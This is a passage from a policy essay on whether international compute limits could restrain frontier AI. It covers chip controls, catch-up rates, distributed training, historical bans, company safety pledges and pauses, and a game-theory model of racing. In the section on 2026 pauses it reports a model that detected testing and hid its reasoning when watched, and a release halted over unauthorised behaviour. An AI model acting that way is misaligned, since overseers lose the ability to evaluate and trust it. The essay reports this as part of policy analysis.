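Controls on a rival also give it a motive to build its own chip supply, which a shared limit might not. Beijing turned down H200 chips to protect its own chip industry, and DeepSeek is adapting its software to run on Huawei's chips. Both moves make sense for a country that expects America to cut it off. If both countries accepted the same limit on compute, China would have less need for an independent supply, and its existing AI chips would be easier to count than if it had obtained them through smugglers and intermediaries.

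China may not have tried as hard as it could. Chan (2026) told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers do not aim for AGI and want AI mainly as a practical tool. The seven-month gap is therefore the result of competition between companies that are short of chips, under a government that has other priorities. If Beijing decided its security depended on reaching superintelligence first, it could pool all its companies' chips in one project. Estimates drawn from the past three years might then overstate how long America could safely wait.

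## How quickly small or hidden developers could catch up

China can build large data centres in the open, but a small state, a criminal group or a company hiding from its regulator would have to work with far fewer chips. If such a developer could soon build a dangerous system anyway, even an agreement that bound China and every big AI company would fail.

### Training a model and running one

Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running the finished model takes only a few, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). The parameters of the top open-weight models take up about a terabyte and fit on a portable hard drive. A hidden group can therefore use a model that it could not have trained.

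The table shows what different numbers of chips can train in 100 days if each chip does 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, about what developers get from an Nvidia H100. The compute estimates are from Epoch AI, which calls its figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative. The last row comes from Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

| Model | Training compute (operations) | Chips needed for 100 days |
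|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 145,000 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 19,000 |
| Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1,700 |
| Largest models trained over the internet by the end of 2025 | 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> to 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 17 to 170 |

A small state or a rich company could hide 1,700 chips much more easily than 145,000. AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, so 1,700 would cost tens of millions. Moonshot used a training run of that size to build a model that scored 148 on Epoch's index, just below the 150 scored by GPT-5, which OpenAI had released almost six months earlier. But Moonshot also needed chips for experiments, in addition to that run.

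Nobody knows how many chips are already unaccounted for. Barnett cites a March 2026 case in which American prosecutors charged a technology company's co-founder with diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. If the charge is true, the diverted chips probably number in the tens of thousands, enough for a training run the size of GPT-5's if one buyer held them all.

### How far open-weight models trail

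A group with only a few chips depends on what others publish. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It had earlier put the average at three months.

Other tests suggest a longer lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models trail by about seven months on a spatial reasoning test that uses photos of half-assembled furniture. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones, which developers cannot train for, and finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may arise because the outside services that run open models for private tests sometimes run them badly. The UK AI Security Institute estimates a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks.

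Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. The four-month figure is out of date because Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since May.

A small group may be able to run a model close to the frontier within four to eight months, but only as long as Moonshot, Z.ai and a few other companies keep publishing the models they build in large data centres. Companies have changed their minds about this before. Epoch AI notes that Baidu began publishing its models after DeepSeek's success, while Alibaba has recently leaned towards keeping its own closed.

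### How fast the compute requirement falls

A developer with few chips can also wait until training takes less compute. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. At those rates, a result that takes 9,000 chips today would take between 150 and 3,000 a year from now.

The two ends of this range measure different things. The factor of 3 comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, which covers only pretraining, up to 2023. The factor of 60 comes from Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes gains from refining them after pretraining. For each score on the Artificial Analysis index, Scher found the smallest training run that had reached it so far and measured how quickly that minimum fell. A weighted average over the scores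 gives a factor of about 60 a year, and the median gives 16.

Two of Alibaba's models illustrate the faster rates. Qwen3-30B-A3B beat the seven-and-a-half-month-older Qwen2.5-72B with about a tenth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance would fall by a factor of about 40 a year.

Scher's figures are for catching up, which is probably easier than going first. Followers know that the capability is possible, may have some idea how the leader achieved it, and can train on the leader's outputs.

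The data are also thin. At one score in Scher's analysis, the compute requirement fell by a factor of almost 30,000 a year, and at another it only halved. The first case begins with xAI's Grok 3, which Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched about a week later with far less compute. Methods did not improve that much in a week, so xAI had probably used its chips inefficiently. When a critic objected that the result depended on such models, Scher removed Grok 3 and another suspect model. This lowered the average yearly factor from 57 to 44 and left the median at 16.

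Both researchers are very uncertain. Scher's own best guess is a factor of 20 a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho now guesses 10, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. He suspects that much of the gain comes from better training data, including data that other models generate, rather than better algorithms.

Experiments give lower figures than earlier work, which put the total gain in compute efficiency between 2012 and 2023 at a factor of 22,000. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues removed well-known innovations from small models to see how much compute each one saved. Together, these innovations reduced compute by less than a factor of 10, and other innovations in the literature accounted for less than another factor of 10.

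Much of the difference seems to come from a few methods that save more compute as training runs get bigger. One is the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Ho reports that it needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design in a run of 10<sup>15</sup> operations, and 26 times less in a run 30 times larger. Some of what looks like steady invention may therefore come from developers training bigger models. Gundlach's later *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts progress at only about 1.6 times a year if model size and data stay fixed.

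However, the experiments in the first of these papers went no higher than 10<sup>18</sup> operations, and GPT-5 used tens of millions of times more. Nobody has checked whether the same pattern holds at that scale.

### How long a holdout would have to wait

Suppose a holdout has one hundredth of the compute that a dangerous system needs and cannot get any more chips. If the requirement falls by a factor *g* every year, the holdout has to wait

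log(100) / log(*g*) years.

That is 4.2 years if *g* is 3, 2 years if it is 10, and 1.1 years if it is 60. The training run then takes a few more months.

All three waits are too short for a permanent ban to rely on. But even the shortest is longer than "about the same time", which the futility claim requires. It is about as long as the extra year or two that Amodei wants for safety research.

The wait would probably be longer than calculated, because the calculation assumes that methods keep improving at the usual rate during the restriction. The restriction would stop the developers who run most of the large experiments, and in Whitfill and colleagues' model, better methods depend on such experiments. If some methods help only in larger training runs, part of the progress would also end when the runs stop growing.

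The highest estimates would also no longer apply, because they measure how fast followers reproduce something that already exists. If a restriction stops everyone else from building the dangerous system, the holdout would have to build the first one with a hundredth of the chips, without a system to copy or proof that one is possible.

If the restriction halves the pace of progress, every wait doubles. The table also includes a holdout with a thousandth of the necessary compute. The holdout in the first example would be in this position if the dangerous system needed ten times as much compute.

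| Yearly fall in the compute requirement | Hundredth of the compute, usual pace | Hundredth, half pace | Thousandth, usual pace | Thousandth, half pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 9.8 years | 19.6 years | 14.7 years | 29.4 years |
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 8.4 years | 6.3 years | 12.6 years |
| 10 times | 2 years | 4 years | 3 years | 6 years |
| 60 times | 1.1 years | 2.2 years | 1.7 years | 3.4 years |

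Some holdouts would need less time than this. Researchers have published many methods that a small developer has yet to try, and open-weight models can help it do research. A group that wants one harmful skill does not need a system that is good at everything. For example, the smallest model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 scored 84% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 97% for R1, although its score on graduate-level science questions was less than half of R1's.

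Barnett thinks governments would have to restrict some AI research to hold AI back for more than a few months. The table supports him if progress is fast. But if progress is 3 times a year or less, a limit on compute alone could hold back a developer with a hundredth of the chips for several years.

### Splitting a training run across many sites

A holdout might also hide a large number of chips by spreading them over many small sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two ways of using chips spread across sites. Big companies can link several of their data centres, which does little to hide them. Communities can also pool scattered computers over the internet, which would be harder for a government to control.

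The obstacle is communication, because the chips constantly have to share the changes they make to the model during training. Epoch AI calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 in the ordinary way over home internet connections would take about 5,000 years. A method called DiLoCo avoids most of this traffic by letting each site train its own copy for up to 500 steps before the sites combine their changes.

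In the meantime, the sites' copies of the model diverge, which wastes compute. Eight sites need 1.5 times as much compute as a single data centre to get the same result. If the trend continued, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much. At a tenfold yearly improvement in methods, a developer could make up that difference in about nine months.

The results so far are modest. The largest models trained this way by the end of 2025 used about a thousandth of the compute of Grok 4. One of them, INTELLECT-1, would score about 98 on Epoch's index, compared with about 126 for the original GPT-4. Barnett cites a newer project, Covenant-72B, which trained a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet.

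Training runs conducted over the internet have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that scattered developers can find enough computers to do this before 2030. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project to date, could at its peak have trained a model about the size of GPT-4 in 100 days. A network with about $30 billion worth of equipment, as much as Bitcoin's, could match a 2025 frontier run.

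A network of thousands of strangers would be little use to a developer who wants to stay hidden, because some of them will be informers. A state or company that secretly owns every site in the network is a more serious worry. It could make 145,000 chips harder to find by splitting them among a hundred buildings, but it would still have to get them.

### What governments could lose the power to stop

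Barnett asks which developments could leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they all agreed to do so. He and Scher, the source of the highest estimate of algorithmic progress, both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours an international halt. The agreement Barnett has in mind would ban training above a compute threshold, put all large groups of chips in monitored data centres, and restrict research that would make the threshold useless. It would still let people run existing models.

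He divides the dangers to such an agreement into four groups and judges how easily governments could reverse each one:

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing control of hardware | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new ones | Developers learn to fool the monitoring |
| Thresholds stop working | Algorithmic progress; new kinds of AI that need less training compute | Distributed training; failure of limits on research | |
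| Dangerous models exist | Someone builds one; someone releases one; someone releases one that can survive without people | | |
| Politics | | Society depends on AI or strongly supports it; power shifts between countries | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspection; nobody punishes violations |

The dangers also make each other worse. Untracked chips are more dangerous if developers can link them, and more dangerous still if better methods let developers use fewer of them.

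Barnett worries most about the creation of a dangerous model because, once one exists, governments would have to control even the few chips needed to run it. Deleting the model would not solve this problem, because developers make many copies during training and nobody yet knows how to prove to a rival government that none are left.

He recommends five measures that governments could take now without halting anything:

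- Find out where AI chips are, act against smuggling, and require new chips to report their location. Sell fewer chips directly to small buyers and let them rent computing power instead.
- Keep chipmaking in few hands by limiting exports of the machines it requires.
- Pay for research on ways to tell what a chip is doing, so that a future agreement can allow ordinary use while preventing banned training.
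- Require developers to report capabilities, incidents and stocks of chips, and protect employees who expose wrongdoing.
- Start exchanging information with China, for example about the locations of large data centres.

Barnett says these measures would cost relatively little today, but he gives no estimate. The advice on small buyers would send universities and start-ups to a handful of cloud companies, some of which also develop frontier AI. That would increase the influence of companies that he expects to lobby against restraint.

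Barnett's definition of a dangerous model creates another problem because it includes any system that can substantially help develop a directly harmful one. AI systems already do part of Anthropic's research with only high-level supervision. If such systems meet the definition, an agreement could no longer leave people free to run existing models, and that freedom is what limits the burden of Barnett's plan.

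He also admits that nobody knows where the points of no return are, and concludes that governments should act early. This is reasonable for cheap measures such as a register of chips, but it is a poor guide to expensive ones, because it would have supported them five years ago and will still support them in five years.

The technology may not be ready in time either. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the devices a treaty would need most, such as tamper-proof meters on chips, are the least developed. It cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years before enough chips have them. Over five and a half years, the shortest total, the compute requirement would fall about 400-fold if it fell 3-fold each year, and about 300,000-fold if it fell 10-fold each year. A threshold set today would be far too high by then. This is a reason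 to start work on the devices soon, as Barnett recommends, but an agreement in the next few years would have to rely on cruder forms of inspection.

Some of the measures can be useful even to governments that do not want a halt. For example, a country that relies on export controls to stay ahead of China needs to know where its chips have gone.

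## Who has obeyed and who has broken earlier bans and pledges

A chip register is of little use unless most governments and companies obey the limits it is meant to support. Bans on other technologies give some idea of how many would. Nearly all had at least one holdout, as expected under premise 1. But the futility claim also requires that the holdouts got the banned technology about as soon as they would have without the ban, which is much harder to show.

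### Weapons that governments wanted

In 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975, then raised the possible total to 25 (Kennedy, 1963, *The President's News Conference*). More than 60 years later, there are nine. China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea have joined the United States, Russia, Britain and France.

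The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, forbids its members to acquire nuclear weapons, except for the five that had tested one before 1967. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. North Korea joined, cheated, withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Heavy sanctions have not made it give up its weapons. Iraq and Libya ran secret programmes as members, but neither got a bomb. South Korea and Taiwan abandoned their programmes under American pressure.

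Kennedy's forecast does not show what would have happened without the treaty. He expected nuclear weapons to spread "unless we are successful" in talks on banning nuclear tests, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a partial test ban that August. Some countries may also have held back because bombs are expensive or because an ally already protected them.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, expect AI regulation to go much like nuclear arms control, which they call imperfect because it has not stopped the spread of the bomb. They therefore think regulation is unlikely to prevent AI from greatly speeding up economic growth. But they are asking whether regulation could prevent this for several decades, and they accept that it may cause a delay. A restriction meant to gain five or ten years would succeed if it worked as well as the nuclear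 treaty, whose one defector took 36 years to test a bomb.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has a much worse record. It bans developing and stockpiling biological weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped write it, then broke it with a programme that employed tens of thousands of people. From the early 1970s, part of that programme, an organisation called Biopreparat that posed as a civilian drug maker, developed weapons from diseases such as anthrax and smallpox. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. The West learned how big the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Russia admitted it in 1992. Nobody punished Russia, and talks on adding inspections to the convention collapsed in 2001.

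The United States had closed its own offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, and a less scrupulous rival took the lead, as the self-defeat claim predicts. But the Soviet Union gained little from that lead. It never used the weapons in a war, and America still had nuclear weapons to deter it. Amodei's second condition for an agreement with China, that cheating should bring no decisive military advantage, held here. It might not hold for a secret lead in superintelligence.

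Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who later moved to the United States, said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo was less successful than the Soviet state. It had money and trained scientists, but the anthrax and botulinum weapons it tried to make in the early 1990s did not work.

### Goods that people could sell

Manufacturers used the gas CFC-11 to make insulating foam until scientists found that it helps destroy the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries agreed to stop producing it by 2010 at the latest, and most did. *Lessons for COP30*, an article from the environmental news site Earth.Org, credits the protocol with phasing out 98% of ozone-depleting substances.

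In 2018, Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported that CFC-11 emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year since 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Campaigners found Chinese foam companies that admitted using the gas because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019, other researchers used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half of the rise to eastern China. The Chinese government raided factories and tightened monitoring, and global emissions fell by about a quarter between 2018 and 2019, to roughly their level before the rise.

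The cheating lasted about six years. The illegal rise in annual emissions was only about 4% of the pre-protocol level, which had exceeded 300,000 tonnes a year in the late 1980s.

Britain had far less success in keeping its industrial technology at home. According to a history published by Grove Atlantic, a 1719 law forbade craftsmen to emigrate to France or any other rival country and penalised anyone who enticed them. Later laws banned the export of tools and machines. According to Macmillan's *Agents of Industrialization*, skilled workers could not legally leave until 1825, and textile machinery could not be legally exported until 1843, but many ambitious workers slipped out and introduced British methods abroad.

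Jeremy (1977), in *Damming the Flood*, studied the records of the Board of Trade, which coordinated much of Britain's effort to control exports during the Industrial Revolution. He found that the policy became increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce, despite the ingenuity of the officials in charge. A blog post on his work, *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, describes smugglers loading heavy machinery at major ports. Its author thinks a modern state can do much better, because even foreign companies now go out of their way to obey American export rules.

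Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that England failed to meaningfully slow the spread of its technology. This is the best historical support for the futility claim. Richard Arkwright patented his water-powered spinning machine in 1769. Samuel Slater memorized the design, left England in 1789, and got a copy working in the United States about 20 years after the patent. But nobody knows how much of that gap was due to the law and how much to a shortage of money and good mechanics in America.

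Many British industrialists opposed the bans. According to Grace's Guide's *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution*, they objected partly because the bans lost them customers and encouraged other countries to work harder on their own machines. People now make the same two objections to controls on chips.

### Experiments that scientists gave up

In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked biologists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different organisms). They worried, for example, about putting genes from tumour viruses into bacteria. The pause was voluntary, and nobody is known to have broken it during the seven months or so before the conference at Asilomar agreed on precautions and ended it.

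Some researchers broke the rules that followed once more was at stake. In 1977, a San Francisco team racing to clone the insulin gene used a piece of carrier DNA before the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had approved it. In 1980, Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried gene therapy on two patients abroad without his university's permission, and the NIH took away some of his funding. Officials meanwhile relaxed the rules as the dangers that Berg's group had feared did not appear, so in at least this case a temporary pause did not become a permanent ban.

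Human germline editing means changing an embryo's genes in a way that future generations can inherit. In November 2018, He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child from the experiment was born later. Chinese guidelines already forbade this but set no criminal penalty. A court nevertheless sentenced He to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and China added a specific offence to its criminal law in 2021.

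A Russian biologist, Denis Rebrikov, said in 2019 that he also wanted to produce gene-edited babies. Russia's health ministry called the plan premature, and he is not known to have gone ahead. A survey published in 2020 by Françoise Baylis and colleagues found 75 countries that prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo and none that explicitly allowed it. By late 2025, nobody had publicly reported another edited baby, although investors had begun to back American start-ups that hope to make the procedure safe.

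### What separates the cases

| Ban | Prize for breaking it | How visible the inputs are | Possible suppliers | Penalty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Very large | Reactors and enrichment plants are hard to hide | Few | Sanctions, sometimes air strikes | Five more nuclear states in over 60 years |
| Biological weapons | Doubtful | Much the same equipment as for vaccines | Many | None in practice | One huge secret programme and some smaller ones |
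| CFC-11 | Small savings | Gas shows up in the air | Many small factories | Raids and closures | Cheating for about six years |
| British machinery and workers | Large | Knowledge is invisible | Thousands of workers | Weakly enforced | Failure and repeal |
| Recombinant DNA | A few months' head start | Hidden until publication | A small number of laboratories | Lost funding and reputation | No known breach of the pause |
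| Germline editing | Fame, with little medical benefit | Hidden until someone talks | Many fertility clinics | Prison | Three known births |

Neither a large reward nor easily hidden inputs are enough on their own to make a ban fail. Nuclear weapons offer a government more than anything else in the table, but they have spread slowly because the materials are scarce and the plants are hard to hide. The inputs for editing embryos are easy to hide, yet there are few edited babies. The British bans, which failed most completely, involved both a large reward and knowledge that a worker could carry in his head.

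AI now has features of both the nuclear and the British case. The potential gains are huge, and frontier training needs chips that only a few companies can make. If algorithmic progress lets developers use far fewer chips, AI limits will become more like the British bans, and a ban that could hold for five years might not last twenty.

Penalties depend on whether a government wants to apply them. China could close the foam factories because it had accepted the rule and had power over the people breaking it, but nobody had that power over the Soviet government. An American or Chinese company that breaks an AI agreement could be stopped as the foam makers were, as long as its own government wanted the agreement to hold. If either government were itself the holdout, the Soviet case would be the better guide.

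### What treaties achieve on average

Six cases chosen because they are well known may not be typical. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) tried to include every study that had measured a treaty's effects. The team searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records over ten years, Hoffman says in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. They found 224 evaluations and combined the results of the 82 better ones.

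The synthesis puts each result on a common scale, the Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its uncertainty. A larger Z-statistic can mean a bigger effect or more data, so the synthesis is better evidence of whether treaties work than of how well they work.

*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that of six policy areas, only trade and finance treaties consistently did what governments intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect. Some treaties may even have done harm. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, for example, was associated with an increase in child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suspect that repressive governments sign such treaties for diplomatic credit, knowing that they will face few consequences for breaking them.

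The team also compared four treaty features: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was associated with better results. This counts against an AI agreement that relies on reports and inspections alone. Inspection may still be necessary, because nobody can punish a violation they haven't detected.

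Other findings are more encouraging for a small, temporary agreement. Treaties negotiated by fewer countries tended to have larger effects, possibly because large groups weaken the text to satisfy everyone. Effects were also larger around the time of signing than at later legal stages, which suggests that negotiation itself changes behaviour.

Poirier and Hoffman write that many treaties have either failed or not been studied rigorously enough, so the synthesis does not establish that most treaties are useless. The average for a whole policy area can also hide a success such as the Montreal Protocol, and treaties that nearly every country joins are hard to evaluate because few non-members are left for comparison. The synthesis could include only the small share of treaties that somebody had evaluated. The Earth.Org article wrongly describes it as an analysis of 250,000 agreements, which is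 roughly how many treaties exist.

High compliance can also be misleading. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that governments often keep treaties because they agreed only to what they would have done anyway. On that view, wide compliance with the ban on germline editing is weak evidence of how countries would treat a ban on something they badly wanted.

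### Cheating that nobody found

Any count of cheats leaves out those who were never caught. How many it misses depends on how quickly outsiders discover violations. If a secret programme has a 5% chance of discovery each year, it has about a 60% chance of still being secret after ten years, so for every two programmes discovered within ten years, about three would remain secret. If the yearly chance is 50%, only about one in a thousand stays hidden that long.

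Illegal CFC-11 production is hard to hide, because the gas reaches measuring stations whatever the factories report. Biological weapons programs are easier to hide. The Soviet program Biopreparat ran for about 15 years before a defector exposed it, and he might never have left. Even nuclear weapons can escape notice for a while. South Africa built six bombs before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the world got confirmation only in 1993, after the government had dismantled them.

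The known cases therefore understate how many governments break bans on biological weapons, and probably on anything else that can be made in an ordinary laboratory. For AI, the number of hidden violations would depend on whether breaking a ban required a large data centre or only a few rented rooms.

The historical record also omits much of the restraint, though it includes the famous violations. A government that considers building a bomb and decides against it usually leaves nothing for historians to count.

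### Pledges that depend on rivals

AI companies have a short record, and their pledges have mostly been voluntary. In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to hold back dangerous models until it had adequate safeguards. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* notes that other leading companies then released their own versions.

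Obsolete also found a promise that Anthropic had not kept as written. The company's safety levels rise with the danger of a model, and in 2023 it promised to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. In May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections but without the detailed warning tests it had promised for level 4. Anthropic replied that it had rewritten this promise in October 2024, before it released a level 3 model, and that the current policy did set capability thresholds for level 4.

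Anthropic made a much bigger change in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it had no significant lead over competitors.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 had already allowed the company to lower its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Rodriguez sums up the clause as "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well." This describes the incentive fairly but omits the conditions. Before lowering its requirements, OpenAI must confirm that the rival has released such a system, announce the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

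Anthropic and OpenAI have both in effect written "someone else will build it anyway" into their own rules. They have some reason to, since a company that stops while equally advanced competitors continue may gain the world very little time. But Anthropic's exception will apply in most of the situations where a pause would matter. Amodei puts the leading American companies only a few months apart, so a significant lead is rare (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety*). OpenAI's conditions are stricter as written, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

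### The pauses of 2026

Despite these exceptions, both companies held something back in 2026. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model between February and June, and Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk" of a several-month lead as a result.

OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. It used the time to improve security and run more tests. Rodriguez reports that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, but OpenAI released it.

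In September, OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models to do more safety work, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that the company also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September, after its researchers raised concerns about unauthorised behaviour. Holding back a finished model costs a company more in lost sales than promising to be careful.

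Anthropic's delay in November was smaller in that respect, since the AI Futures Project expects it to set dangerous capabilities back by only two or three days. But Mathur reports that, alongside the delay, the company is moving more than 100 extra employees to safety projects and has fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It has also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. But it had released new versions of Fable and Mythos three weeks earlier.

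Tech Trenches objects that outsiders never saw Anthropic's original training date and won't see when training starts, so they cannot confirm the delay. He still believes the company postponed something, because it had already disclosed a delay to investors in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

### Whether rivals matched the pauses

Competitors have quickly copied commitments that required little sacrifice. After Anthropic promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside the company, OpenAI promised the same. Zvi Mowshowitz calls both promises excellent but says neither company has given its evaluators the full employee-like access it offered, partly because each has trade secrets to protect.

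Amodei describes one way good practices spread. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such messages, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This may well persuade companies to publish risk reports, but it is less likely to persuade a rival to leave its chips idle.

Competitors also praised the September calls for a slowdown. Altman and Musk supported Amodei, though The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026) noted that it was unclear how far the companies would go. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wrote that the details needed work but the "direction is correct", according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026).

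Anthropic kept selling new models while OpenAI held back. It released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the same month OpenAI paused training and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. When Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November, OpenAI responded the same day with a proposal rather than a matching delay. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. They ask other developers to make the same commitment, starting with a threshold based on whether people can reliably monitor a model.

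It is harder to say whether anyone gained from a rival's pause. OpenAI cited the competitive harm from its September pause as a reason for common standards, but a company that wants rules for its rivals has a motive to emphasise that harm. Amodei has a similar motive when he says how much of its lead Anthropic gave up. Neither company has published figures on customers lost during a pause, and they released so many models in 2026 that a change in sales would be hard to attribute to one delay.

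These events fit the assurance game better than the prisoner's dilemma. Companies that cared only about winning would not have paused at all, and if the companies had trusted each other, they would have paused together. Anthropic's first slowdown pledge, in June, applied only if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches called it "a pledge that never has to be kept", because one rival would always refuse. By November, Anthropic was willing to act alone, but only for six weeks.

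A company that pauses alone may soon fall further behind than it would today. Rodriguez points out that a month's pause now puts a company about a month behind. If a rival's AI systems could do all of its research, the rival might make several months' progress in that time and also improve the systems doing the research. A company that would accept a six-week delay now might then refuse even a one-week delay, unless a law made its rivals pause too.

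## Whether rival states would agree to limits and detect cheating

A national law can make competing companies pause together, but the United States and China would need an agreement to do the same. Both governments would have to prefer mutual restraint to a race, and each would need to find out in time if the other cheated.

### When a pause serves a state's own interest

Critics of a moratorium often assume that each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to work out when that is true. In its model, two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. Either state may win safely, or someone may lose control of the system, in which case both suffer.

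A safe win is worth 1. A safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. Loss of control costs each state *C*, which can be much larger than 1. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but its system then has only an 85% chance of being safe, a figure that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses is slower, but its system is certain to be safe. Its expected payoff is

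*p* × [*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + (1 − *p*) × [*s*′(1 − *W*) − (1 − *s*′)*C*]

where *p* is its chance of winning, and *s* and *s*′ are the chances that its own system and its rival's are safe.

Take two equally capable states and a prize that goes entirely to the winner. With the settings of the model's main example, a state that races against a pausing rival wins about 82% of the time. Suppose that losing control is four times as bad as winning is good. The table shows how one state's payoffs change with the chance of catastrophe that its leaders expect from racing:

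| | 5% chance | 15% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, its rival pauses | 0.61 | 0.20 | −0.41 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.18 | −0.85 |
| It pauses, its rival races | 0.02 | −0.31 | −0.80 |
| Best choice | Race | Do what the rival does | Pause |

The states are in a prisoner's dilemma at 5% and an assurance game at 15%. At 30%, a state should pause even if its rival races. The game changes at about 8% and again at about 26%.

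Roussel and colleagues keep the chance at 15% and vary the damage instead. In their formulas, a mutual pause becomes stable once *C* exceeds about 1.6, and pausing is best whatever the rival does once *C* exceeds about 8.9.

Leaders also need less trust in their rival to pause if they think catastrophe is more likely. If they put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, they should pause only if they think their rival is at least 68% likely to do the same. At 15%, that threshold falls to 31%.

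A smaller prize also makes a pause easier to sustain. If the loser kept 30% of the prize, the two thresholds for *C* would fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that some analysts expect espionage to make any lead short-lived, and that the political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could overcome the countermeasures that protect nuclear deterrents. Bessent's claim that there is "no day after tomorrow" if China wins implies a *W* close to 1, which makes a pause hardest to sustain.

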